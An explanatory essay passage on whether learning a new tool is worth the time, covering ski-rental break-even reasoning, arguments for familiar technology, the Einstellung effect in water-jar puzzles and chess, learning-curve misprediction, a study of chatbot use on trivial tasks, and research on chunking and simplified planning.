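The best rule also depends on what the person wants to minimise. If the skier has a 5% chance of giving up after each trip, buying at once has the lowest average cost. Fujiwara and Iwama, in *Average-Case Competitive Analyses for Ski-Rental Problems*, instead minimise the average ratio of the skier's cost to the cost of the best choice. This measure heavily penalises buying skis and using them once, so their skier rents four or five times before buying. If the expected number of trips is 10 or fewer, their skier never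 buys.

### What changes with real tools

The ski-rental guarantees assume that the analyst knows how long learning will take and how much time it will save. In *XKCD*, a reply to Munroe's chart, Sweigart (2025) objects that people know neither the learning time nor how often they will use the result. The model also assumes that the full saving starts as soon as the learning ends, which is often wrong. If the analyst's first three scripted reports take 4, 3 and 2 hours, the start-up time grows by 6 hours and the break-even point moves from 10 reports to 13.

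This slow start can be long for typists who change keyboard layouts. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, 14 typists in a 1944 US Navy study needed an average of 52 hours of training on the Dvorak layout to get back to their old speed. In a later government study, described in *Dvorak keyboard layout*, typists needed 100 hours. August Dvorak ran the Navy experiments on his own layout, so the 52-hour figure is less trustworthy. A typist who became 5% faster on the new layout would have to do about 1,100 hours' worth of typing to recover 52 hours of training, or 2,100 hours' worth to recover 100.

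Experts have more to lose by switching. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a person who gets better at a technology by using it but loses some of that skill when they switch, and loses more when the technological leap is bigger. An earlier version of the paper shows that a highly skilled person may do best never to switch, while a less skilled one keeps switching and eventually overtakes them. If the analyst could already write a report in 1.5 hours with the spreadsheet, the script would save only half an hour per report, and the analyst would need to write 40 reports to break even. Refusing to switch can therefore be sensible, although people also misjudge how much they would lose by switching.

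It can help to learn in stages. Suppose 4 hours learning the spreadsheet's more advanced formulas would cut each report to 2 hours, and another 16 hours of learning would lead to the 1-hour script. Learning only the formulas is then fastest for between 4 and 16 reports. For 10 reports, it takes 24 hours in total, compared with 30 for either the old spreadsheet or the script. Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rawitz (2008), in *Rent, Lease or Buy*, treat each step as a separate ski-rental problem and show that the 1.58 bound still holds if the time a person has already spent counts towards the next step.

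The old and new tools may also have different error rates. If 10% of spreadsheet reports and 2% of scripted ones need 5 hours of corrections, the script saves an average of another 0.4 hours per report and breaks even on the ninth. But if each scripted report also has a 5% chance of an unfamiliar fault that takes 40 hours to repair, the expected loss is 2 hours per report, which cancels the saving.

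A deadline can rule out learning. With 10 hours left, the analyst can't spend 20 learning to script, however many reports are coming. Boing Boing (2013) similarly objects to Munroe's chart because large blocks of free time are scarce. That scarcity can also be a reason to learn early. If the reports fall due in busy months, when an hour is worth twice as much as in a quiet month, learning in a quiet month is worthwhile after only 5 reports.

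Skills that transfer to other work also lower the break-even point. If the analyst would need 10 of the 20 hours of learning for another project anyway, only the other 10 count against the reports, and the break-even point falls to 5 reports. The work of building a causal model of a system can carry over in a similar way. Readers commenting on *Automate to save mental energy, not time* add that a script documents how a task works and makes it easier to hand over.

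Sweigart complains that the chart leaves out the practice a person gets from automating a task, which makes the next one quicker to automate, and that using AI removes this benefit. But having AI write the script can also save most of the 20 hours needed to get started. Learning to do it by hand is worthwhile only if the practice is worth more than the hours saved, for instance because the analyst must be able to check the results.

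Finally, tools go out of date. Boing Boing suggests halving the chart's figures because many routine tasks change within five years. Suppose that after each report there is a 5% chance that the analyst's work ends and a separate 5% chance that a change in the data format makes the script useless. The expected number of uses falls from 20 to about 10.3, so learning is barely worthwhile.

*On Capital Investment* (Azar, Bartal and colleagues, 1999) studies a factory that keeps getting offers of new machines. If machines that are cheaper to run always cost more to buy, the factory can keep its total cost within 6.83 times the lowest cost possible in hindsight. The paper's rule includes waiting to buy again until the factory has spent about 29% of the last machine's price on production. For the analyst, this would mean using the script for about 6 hours before learning another tool. If later machines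 can be cheaper both to buy and to run, no rule can keep the total cost within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible, because the factory may buy just before a better machine appears.

### The case for the familiar tool

In software, choosing a tool also commits other people to maintaining it. In *Choose Boring Technology*, McKinley (2015) suggests a company should act as if it had about three "innovation tokens" to spend on new technology. He prefers established tools mainly because people know how those tools fail. He also thinks the work of keeping a system running almost always far exceeds any inconvenience in building it. If the analyst's script needs an hour of maintenance for every report, the saving halves and the break-even point doubles to 20.

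McKinley's examples come from the online marketplace Etsy, where he used to work. The company hired Python programmers and, to give them something to do, built an extra layer of software that took years to remove. Later it built its activity feeds with tools it already had, even though a specialised database might have made the job much simpler. Use of the feeds then grew twentyfold while nobody worked on them. The familiar tools were good enough, though the specialised database might have done as well or better. McKinley also accepts that some jobs need a new tool, and Etsy adopted one for text search because building it with existing tools was impractical.

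The programmer Addy Osmani, in a post quoted in *Innovation Tokens* (2026), similarly advises looking for the "least-worst tool across many jobs". Suppose the analyst has five kinds of task and will do each 10 times. Learning a specialised tool for each kind takes 100 hours in total and saves an hour per use, or 50 hours overall. Learning one general tool takes 20 hours and saves half an hour per use, or 25 hours overall, so only the general tool saves more time than it takes to learn.

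The programmer Hillel Wayne explains in *Use the Wrong Tool for the Job* why an unsuitable tool can still work well. He uses "impedance" for the extra complexity caused by a poor fit between tool and problem, such as the workarounds needed to make a slow language run fast. But people can handle more complexity in a tool they know well, because they remember familiar patterns as single units and know the simple solutions. Wayne thinks this usually outweighs the impedance. He adds that impedance grows as a system has to do more, and that some companies eventually moved away from their original languages.

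He points out an awkward consequence of his own argument. A team that knows only Fortran, a language designed for scientific calculation, has a good reason to build a website in it, and then to write every supporting tool in it too. Each choice may be sensible given what the team knows, but together they may require far more work than learning a more suitable language at the start.

*Against Innovation Tokens* (2024) argues, contrary to McKinley, that using several tools together causes more trouble than using a new one. For example, a team that wants one component in Haskell, a less common language, might write everything else in the more familiar Ruby to save innovation tokens. The team would then need people who know both languages and two sets of systems for testing and releasing the software. Writing everything in Haskell might be easier. By the same reasoning, the analyst may do better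 to move all the reports to scripts than to keep half in spreadsheets and copy figures between them.

The two essays would often lead to the same decision, since both favour using few tools. *Against Innovation Tokens* also warns against assuming that new tools are harder to learn or run. If newer meant harder, people would still write documents in the old typesetting program troff instead of Google Docs. Some new tools are also designed to fix operating problems with older ones.

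### Tools that never enter the plan

A person can only calculate the break-even point for learning a tool they have thought of. Someone who can't sew may throw away a torn jacket without considering a repair, so they never count it as a time when sewing would have been useful. This is a reason to learn more tools than one seems to need, especially ones that are easy to learn and have many uses.

People may also underestimate how often they would use a tool they know about. The analyst might expect to write only 8 more reports, so scripting would save 16 hours, too few to justify learning it. But if scripting also turned out to save 2 hours on each of three other tasks, the total would be 22 hours and learning it would be worthwhile. The same argument applies to every unfamiliar tool, though, and there isn't time to learn them all.

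In *Beating the Averages*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2001) makes a stronger argument about tools people know of but haven't learned. He imagines a programming language of middling power called Blub. Blub programmers can easily see what weaker languages lack, because they use the missing features every day. But a more powerful language just looks strange to them, with extra features they have never needed. Similarly, as a teenager Graham wrote in a version of Basic that didn't support recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and he didn't miss it.

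If Graham is right, the analyst may underestimate how much time scripting would save, because the estimate leaves out things the analyst has never thought of doing. The estimate could also be too high. Graham's argument is a reason to distrust a Blub programmer's opinion of a stronger language, but it doesn't show that any particular unfamiliar language is stronger. Languages can also have different strengths, so people who know only the supposedly better one may overlook what Blub does well.

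Graham's main evidence is Viaweb, an online shop builder he started with Robert Morris in 1995. They wrote most of it in Lisp, and could sometimes copy a competitor's new feature within a day or two. He estimates that 20–25% of the shop editor's code was macros (programs that write other programs) that would have been hard to reproduce in other languages. Yahoo bought the company in 1998.

This is only one success, and other things about the founders or their product might explain it. Graham and Morris already knew Lisp well and didn't have to spend time learning it, so their choice is as good an example of using a familiar tool as of using a powerful one. Graham makes exceptions for short throwaway programs, very simple tasks and programs that must work closely with existing ones.

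### Trying a tool before learning it

Both sides of this argument depend on facts the analyst could partly find out. Suppose the script is equally likely to cut the time per report to 1 hour or only to 2.5 hours, and the analyst expects to write 20 reports. Learning to script would gain 20 hours in the good case and lose 10 in the bad one, an average gain of 5 hours. If the analyst could find out which case applies by running a trial, they would learn to script only in the good case, for an average gain of 10 hours before counting the trial itself. The trial is therefore worth doing if it takes less than 5 hours.

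Trying a tool first can be worthwhile even when learning it outright isn't. With 12 reports expected, learning the script saves 4 hours in the good case and loses 14 in the bad one, so learning it at once loses 5 hours on average. After a trial, the analyst would learn it only in the good case, saving 4 hours half the time, so the trial is worthwhile if it takes less than 2 hours. With only 6 reports, learning the script loses time even in the good case, so a trial has no value because no result could change the decision.

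The writer swyx (2019) argues in *In Defense of Hammers* that people usually have time to evaluate only two to four tools. He recommends deciding on the two or three things a tool must do before comparing features, and says that trial runs often settle the choice quickly. He once used Excel to build a pricing and risk system for a derivatives business with eight-figure revenue, because there was no time or money to hire developers. McKinley suggests first asking how to solve the problem without adding anything new, and writing down exactly what makes that too difficult. That list shows what a trial needs to test.

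Short trials tend to favour the old tool, because people are still learning the new one. A typist who tried the Dvorak layout for an afternoon would find it slower, even if it would be faster after 100 hours. Tutorials can make a new tool look better than it is, since their authors choose examples that work well. The analyst could instead ask a colleague who already writes scripts to produce last month's report, and time the work. This would test the 1-hour figure on a real report without 20 hours of learning, but it wouldn't show how long the analyst would take to become as fast.

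## Why do people keep a familiar method when a better one is available?

Trying a new method only helps people who think to compare it with their usual one. People often fail to make that comparison, even when the better method is simple and takes no time to learn. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles about jars of water.

### The water jars

In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) describe a puzzle in which a person must measure out exactly 100 units of water using three jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The jars have no marks, so the person can only fill them to the top or pour from one into another. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then use it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100 units in the large jar (127 − 21 − 3 − 3).

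After several more puzzles with the same solution, Luchins asked people to measure 20 units with jars that held 23, 49 and 3. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does the shorter 23 − 3.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that in an experiment by Luchins, more than 80% of the people who had practised a long method missed a shorter one. Luchins then gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that had not practised the long method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. A person fails to see a better solution because a familiar one came to mind first.

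Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that a warning helped, and more than half of people found a shorter solution when Luchins told them "Don't be blind".

Luchins also said that practice beyond the first puzzle made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice puzzles. The students then solved two puzzles that allowed either method, one that required the short method, and two more that allowed either.

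| Number of practice puzzles | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the one that required it | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

A single practice puzzle was enough to stop most students from using the short method. After heavier practice, many students could no longer solve a puzzle when the long method failed. The groups averaged only 13 or 14 students, so small differences between them mean little. Students who had just solved 40 similar puzzles may also simply have been bored. Practice did make students faster. Those given one practice puzzle took 32 seconds to solve it, while those given 40 took 18 seconds on the last.

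The students who kept using the long method may have been right to do so. Suppose that looking for a shorter solution takes 5 seconds and that finding one saves 15. After n puzzles without a shortcut, a standard rough estimate of the chance that the next puzzle has one is 1/(n + 2). The expected saving from looking is then 15/(n + 2) seconds, which is 7.5 seconds with no practice, 5 seconds after one puzzle and about 2 seconds after five. On these figures, a student who has solved five puzzles is right not to look, because the expected saving is less than the 5 seconds spent looking. But this doesn't excuse failing the puzzle that required the short method, because a student whose usual method has just failed has good reason to look for another.

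### The shorter checkmate

The students had used their method for only a few minutes. To test whether the effect also occurs in experts, Bilalić and colleagues showed chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that good players learn early. The player sacrifices the queen to draw an enemy piece onto the king's only escape square, and a knight then gives checkmate. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked the players for the shortest way to win and set no time limit.

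Players who missed the shorter mate then got a second position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players who had not seen the first position also got the second.

| Skill level | Average rating | Found the shorter mate when both were possible | Found it when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
| International master | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
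| Master | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar solution, a smothered mate, was available, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as class B players. Its presence therefore lowered the experts' performance on this problem by the equivalent of roughly 600 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent scores about 3% against them.

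The table is based on 34 experts and one position, and a checkmate in five moves wins as surely as one in three. A second experiment dealt with both problems. It used new players and four positions in which the familiar move was good but another was clearly better. The researchers asked for the best move. International masters and grandmasters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. The loss was again equivalent to about 600 points. In a fifth, easier position, all the experts found the best move.

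Among the experts, the familiar move hindered stronger players less, so these results don't support the idea that expertise makes people rigid. Experts did underestimate the effect, though. After seeing both solutions to the first problem, 12 of them guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, but none had.

Everyone in the first experiment noticed the smothered mate first and then looked briefly for something shorter. The candidate masters typically gave up after 8 seconds. When the shorter mate was the only one, they needed two minutes on average to find it. So they may have missed the shorter mate partly because they stopped looking too soon.

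Eye movements suggest that looking longer might not have been enough. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe recordings of candidate masters working on the same two positions. Those with both mates available said they were searching for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and none of them found the shorter mate. They found it once the researchers removed the smothered mate, but took 78 seconds on average, compared with 37 for similar players who had never seen the first position. When the researchers told players that the shorter mate had been there all along, one replied, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

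### When the familiar move is a blunder

The smothered mate and the long water-jar method both work, so people get no sign that they should keep looking. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is bad. They tracked the eyes of 17 expert and 17 novice players on four positions that looked like a well-known checkmate but didn't quite allow it.

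In one position the familiar move was still useful, though not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. These players kept looking at the same corner of the board, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder. No expert played it, and most novices avoided it. Both groups gradually turned their attention to the rest of the board.

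Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the blunders gave players feedback that their first idea was wrong. This fits the water-jar results, where most students with little practice dropped the long method as soon as it failed. However, the evidence for the contrast is limited because only one position had a familiar move good enough to be tempting.

Bilalić and McLeod think the same narrowing of attention explains many other errors, such as doctors accepting a colleague's diagnosis too readily, but this is still a conjecture. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often miss a second, but Sheridan and Reingold note that researchers disagree about why.

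### The paradox of the active user

People who use computers for work have little reason to look for a faster way of doing something when their usual way works. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson called this the "paradox of the active user" in a 1987 essay of that name. They argued that people want to get on with their work, so they skip the manual and put off learning features that would soon save them time. People also interpret a new program in terms of what they already know, so they miss how it differs.

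This explains why beginners use slow methods, but experienced users use them too. Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray examined three sets of data on such habits in *Resolving the Paradox of the Active User* (2004). They found that the inefficient procedures people preferred tended to be general, so people had practised them in many other situations, and to consist of small steps that each produced a visible result immediately. Each result prompts the next step, so the user has little to plan or remember.

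Suppose a writer wants to change the look of 40 headings in a document. Changing one by hand takes 6 seconds, while finding out how to change them all at once takes 2 minutes. Changing all 40 by hand would take 4 minutes, so learning the command would be faster. But a writer who decides one heading at a time compares 6 seconds with 2 minutes, and changing the heading by hand seems better each time. Fu and Gray likewise concluded that people seldom choose a procedure in a single decision. They make a series of small choices, each of which favours the easy next step.

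### Misjudging how fast a skill will grow

Some people try the better method and then give it up, partly because they expect to stay bad at it. In *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) asked 48 people to trace stars while watching their hands only in a mirror. The participants predicted how many stars they would complete in each of four five-minute rounds, once after reading the instructions and again after trying the task for two minutes. The researchers paid them for good performance and for accurate predictions.

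| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted before trying | 8.5 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| Predicted after two minutes | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Actual | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 17.3 |

Before trying the task, people overestimated how well they would do at first. After two minutes they were too pessimistic, especially about the last round, where they completed more than twice as many stars as they had predicted. In a later experiment, people expected the task to take less effort with practice, but underestimated how much less. Those who made larger errors about effort also tended to make larger errors about performance.

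Telling people about the mistake barely helped. In another group, Billeter and colleagues reminded participants after their first attempt that people at this stage predict too low. The average prediction for the first round rose only from 5.3 to 5.4 stars, and the participants completed 8.3. Experience did correct the error, and predictions were about right by the last round.

The error was much smaller on the Dvorak keyboard. After one round of typing, students expected to type about 18 to 20 words in the next, and they typed 20 to 22. Another group valued the keyboard at $8.30 on average before using it and $6.58 afterwards. Billeter and colleagues attribute the drop to pessimism about learning, but the students could also have been right to lower their valuation, since they had just discovered that the keyboard was harder than it looked. All six experiments involved physical skills, so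 the results may not apply to learning a programming language or a statistical method.

If they do apply, people will overestimate the break-even point for a new tool. An analyst who would eventually write a scripted report in 1 hour might expect each one to take 2 after a clumsy first attempt. The analyst would then think that each report saves 1 hour instead of 2, which doubles the apparent break-even point from 10 reports to 20.

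### The competency trap

Practice with a worse method can also make a better one look worse than it is. Barbara Levitt and James March called this a competency trap in *Organizational Learning* (1988). An organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses it more and gets better at it. It never gains enough experience with the superior procedure to make using it worthwhile.

In an invented example, the nth use of an old method takes 40 + 20/n minutes and the nth use of a new one takes 20 + 50/n minutes.

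| Times used | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 2 | 50 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 5 | 44 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 42 minutes | 25 minutes |

Someone who tries each method once and then keeps using whichever was quicker last time will never return to the new one. After ten uses of the old method, they are comparing its 42 minutes with the new method's 70, so the new method looks even worse than it did at first. A second try of the new method would have taken 45 minutes, and after a few more it would have been clearly faster.

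The new method's disadvantage is partly real, because practice has made the old one faster. A beginner who picks the new method has spent less total time by the third use. Someone who has already used the old method ten times has to use the new one six times before coming out ahead. If they have only four jobs left, they should keep the old method, even though they would have done better to start with the new one.

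A person stuck on a familiar method can discover a better one by occasionally using a method that currently looks worse, as Lieder and Griffiths's model does. Timing a colleague who already knows the new method also helps.

### Sensible persistence and error

It is hard for an observer to tell whether someone who keeps an old method is making a mistake, because switching can take more time or effort than it saves. It is easiest to tell when switching takes no time or effort.

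Lieberman, Amir and Carmon (2023) studied a similar choice in *The entrenchment effect*. They paid people online to transcribe text that ran sideways up the page. At the start of the sixth of ten rounds, they offered a switch to a word game for the same pay. Of the 618 people who had earlier rated the game as more enjoyable, 23% kept transcribing. The share was about the same when people had to press a button either to stay or to switch, so inaction alone doesn't explain the result. Carelessness doesn't explain all of it either, because in a separate test only 7% chose transcription when the offer came before they had started.

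People were more likely to stay with the old task the more rounds they had done. UCLA Anderson Review's *The More They Do It, the More Some People Prefer To Continue* summarises a later experiment in which about 16% stayed after two rounds and 27% after eight. Participants didn't know how many rounds were left. Work already done is a good reason to continue only if it has made the old task easier or more pleasant, and the researchers found no sign that people had come to enjoy it more. People did expect switching to feel harder after more rounds. Mixing a few rounds of a more enjoyable task into the transcription reduced the share who stayed from 30% to 22%.

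To test whether staying was a mistake, Lieberman and colleagues moved some people to the game without asking them. Among people who preferred the game, those who were moved rated their satisfaction at 3.4 out of 7, while those who transcribed throughout rated theirs at 2.0. This is good evidence that switching benefits people on average. It is weaker evidence about the quarter or so who choose to stay, because they may like the game only slightly more or find changing tasks unusually tiring. The study is also about enjoyment, and people might be quicker to drop a method that wastes time or money.

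The same kind of test would work for tools. A company could pick half its analysts at random to learn scripting and compare the total hours of both groups, including the time spent learning. If the scripting group spent fewer hours, keeping the spreadsheets was a mistake, at least on average.

An easier test of whether people overlooked a better method or rejected it is to tell them about it. The chess players accepted that the shorter mate was better as soon as they saw it, so they had overlooked it. If an analyst already knows about scripting and says it isn't worth using for the six reports left, someone else can check that calculation. The explanation is more suspect if the analyst would give the same answer with sixty reports left.

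### Using a powerful tool for a trivial job

People can also make the opposite mistake and use an elaborate tool where a simple method would do. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. In three experiments, 2,691 people did short tasks with or without an AI chatbot. The easy tasks included finding the misspelt word in a sentence and adding 27 and 56. The harder ones, such as adding seven numbers, still took less than five minutes.

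In the first experiment, people who could use the chatbot whenever they wanted did so on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had said they would prefer to use AI on only 33%. For easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. The gap may be due to the chatbot's position right below the answer box rather than to people misjudging their own habits. Someone who imagines doing a sum may not imagine having a chatbot so close to hand.

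The second experiment is the most informative, because the researchers decided at random who would use the chatbot. Another group predicted the results.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time working alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Effort working alone (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected AI to save 56 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from chance. On the easy tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. People judged their own speed well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. Most of the time went on writing the request, which took 49 seconds on average, even though people copied 41% of the requests straight from the instructions. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a better model would not reduce the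 time people spend typing.

Yu and colleagues describe much of this use of AI as inefficient, and their timing results support this for the easy tasks. But using the chatbot did reduce the effort people reported, though by only about two thirds as much as they had predicted. The researchers also discarded 4.7% of the answers from people working alone as wrong or careless, compared with 2.3% from people using AI. Someone who dislikes arithmetic, or who would suffer for a wrong answer, could reasonably accept a 10-second delay.

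The third experiment resembles Luchins's. People did two tasks by an assigned method, either with AI or alone, and then chose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. People who started alone used AI about as often as a group that had done no tasks beforehand, so using the chatbot changed behaviour, while working alone did not. Yu and colleagues accept that this may be simple inertia, and they measured the effect only within one session.

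This result is the reverse of the mirror and keyboard results, where a first attempt made people too pessimistic about the new method. One possible reason is that people can easily see when their tracing or typing is clumsy, while a chatbot's answer looks fast even when the question took a long time to write. The timer in these experiments was hidden, so people who used AI never learned how long they had taken. Yu and colleagues did not test whether showing people their times would have changed their minds.

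## What does a learned abstraction save?

A learned abstraction is a stored concept, pattern or routine that lets a person handle many steps as one. Relying on a familiar method can hide a better one, but it also saves a lot of work. Someone driving to the airport, for example, thinks of a few stretches of road and leaves each turn of the wheel to practised routines.

The saving can be very large because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. A problem with 6 steps and 10 choices at each step has 10⁶, or 1,000,000, possible sequences. If the person already knows two intermediate goals that the solution reaches after two and four steps, they can search for a way to the first goal, then to the second, then to the end. Each search covers 10² = 100 sequences, for a total of 300.

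The halfway goals don't have to lie on the shortest route. If using them makes the last stretch 3 steps long instead of 2, the three searches cover 100 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,200 sequences. The solution is one step longer, but finding it takes about a thousandth of the work. A goal that can't lead to the solution is much worse, because the person searches from it in vain and then has to start again.

Griffiths argues that people need intermediate goals only because they have limited computing power. With enough of it, they could plan all the way to the end. Go experts have called some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't identify any goal behind them. Griffiths explains that a program may choose a move for a small expected advantage many steps later, without any intermediate goal.

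### Remembering instead of working it out

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed three chess players positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On the first attempt, a master placed about 16 of roughly 25 pieces correctly, a strong club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others.

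Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A castled king and the pawns in front of it might form one chunk. Short-term memory holds only a few items, but four chunks of four pieces each add up to 16 pieces. Learning the chunks takes a long time. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated from a computer model that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns.

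The original experiment had only three players, and later work changed the theory. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled results from many experiments and found that stronger players do have a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns occur by chance. Masters can also remember several positions shown one after another, which is more than a handful of small chunks could hold. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that masters also learn templates, which are large patterns for common types of position, each with a fixed core and some open slots. The player recognises the core and fills in details such as where a bishop stands, so one template covers many positions.

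A simpler form of learning is to remember the answer. Gordon Logan's instance theory (1988) proposes that people store a separate memory each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, they calculate the answer while also trying to retrieve each stored memory, and use whichever result comes first. The more memories they have, the more likely it is that one will be retrieved quickly.

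For example, suppose calculating an answer takes 2 seconds, and recalling any one memory of it takes a random time between 0 and 6 seconds. If the person starts both at once and uses whichever finishes first, the answer takes 2 seconds with no memories, and on average 1.67 seconds with one, 0.91 with five and 0.29 with twenty. After enough practice, the answer nearly always comes from memory, even though the person never decides to stop calculating.

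Logan and Stuart Klapp tested this with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether statements such as "A + 2 = C" are true. Beginners took longer when the number added was larger, as they would if they were counting through the alphabet. After many sessions, the size of the number hardly mattered. It mattered again when the researchers introduced new letters, so people had mostly learned particular answers instead of a faster way to count.

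Chunks, templates, remembered answers and intermediate goals all let people reuse past computation, but they differ in how widely they apply. Remembering that 17 × 6 = 102 saves time only when that problem comes up again. The multiplication procedure works for any two numbers, but the person has to carry it out each time. A template is in between, because a player recalls most of the position and works out the rest.

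### Leaving things off the map

People also simplify problems they have never seen before. Ho, Abel and colleagues studied this in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), using mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the centre and seven obstacles whose positions changed from maze to maze. A person could consider all seven obstacles when planning a route or ignore some of them.

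The researchers defined the value of a simplified map as

value of a map = result of acting on the plan it produces − number of obstacles on the map

Each step in the maze lowers the score by one point, and so does each obstacle included on the map. An obstacle is therefore worth including only if leaving it out would add more than one step to the route on average. The result depends on the real maze, so a map that omits an important obstacle produces a plan that looks good on the map but fails.

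In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that belonged on the best simplified map. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's predictions. The pattern was similar when the obstacles disappeared after the first move, which forced people to plan in advance.

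People might simply remember the obstacles they passed, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. After navigating the mazes, 78 people saw pairs of obstacles and said which one in each pair had been in the maze. The model again predicted which obstacles they would remember.

Two other groups did no planning. One looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of markers along a planner's route. Their memories explained some, but not all, of the planners' results. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people pointed at them with the mouse, and people were more likely to inspect the ones the model included.

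These results are good evidence that people plan with partial maps, but they don't show how people choose what to leave out. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 possible maps, and the researchers' program planned a route with each one to find the best map. That takes far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues say their procedure isn't meant to describe what people do.

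*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this extra work. In its model, a person starts imagining what will happen before building a complete map. The imagined path guides where they look, and they add an object to the map only if they find that it could affect the path. The model makes useful predictions with only a few of the objects on the map. In a maze, a person would imagine a direct route to the exit and add an obstacle when the route runs into it.

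### Choosing a halfway goal

A person walking from work to an unfamiliar post office might first head for a café they know, because that route is easier to plan, though it may be slightly longer. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* to explain their theory that people choose intermediate goals to reduce the total amount of travel and planning.

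In their experiment, people learned to move around a network of eight locations. The researchers picked 30 networks at random from the 11,117 possible ones and analysed data from 806 people, with 21 to 30 on each network. People could study the full map between trips, but during a trip the screen showed only the connections from their current location. They made 30 longer trips, mixed with very short ones. On the longer trips, the average route length fell from 136% of the shortest possible in the first half of training to 120% in the second, and the average time fell from 10.3 to 7.6 seconds.

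The researchers then asked people to name a stopping point for various trips and compared the answers with several theories. The theory based on planning effort predicted the answers better than two others in which people divide the network into regions. A simple rule that scores each location by how often it lies on the shortest route between two others did better still. People may therefore use something like this rule as a quick substitute for working out how much planning each stop would save.

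The evidence that people used these stops while travelling is weaker. Correa and colleagues looked at trips where someone took one of several equally short routes. The chosen route passed through the stop the person later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected if people picked among those routes at random. People who more often said they would head straight for the destination also took longer routes, but they may just have learned the network less well.

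A halfway goal can also slow a search down, depending on how the person searches. Someone who explores systematically in a grid can save effort by aiming for the midpoint first, but a person wandering at random will often reach the destination without passing through the midpoint, so going there first wastes time.

### Learning a strategy without deriving it

A person can also reuse computation that someone else has done. Griffiths notes that Go players can learn from the recorded games and discussions of earlier generations, so they can draw on more than one lifetime of play. Researchers have tested a direct form of this by computing an efficient planning strategy and teaching it to people.

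*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which a player guides a spider through a web in three steps and collects the reward at each location. The rewards are hidden, but the player can pay $1 to reveal one before moving. Rewards range from −4 to 4 at the first step, −8 to 8 at the second and −48 to 48 at the third. The best strategy is to inspect the final locations first and stop as soon as a 48 appears. If there are six final locations and each has a one-in-four chance of hiding a 48, this takes about 3.3 inspections on average.

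Some people practised with a computer tutor. When they inspected the wrong location, it showed them which one the best strategy would have chosen and made them wait. Others practised without feedback, or learned only whether they had moved in the right direction. The researchers then tested everyone without help and scored them on a scale where 0 is the result of choosing a path at random and 100 that of the best strategy.

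| Test | Practice with the tutor | Practice without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94.4 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning, straight after training | 74.6 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip with hotel prices | 52.2 | 43.9 |

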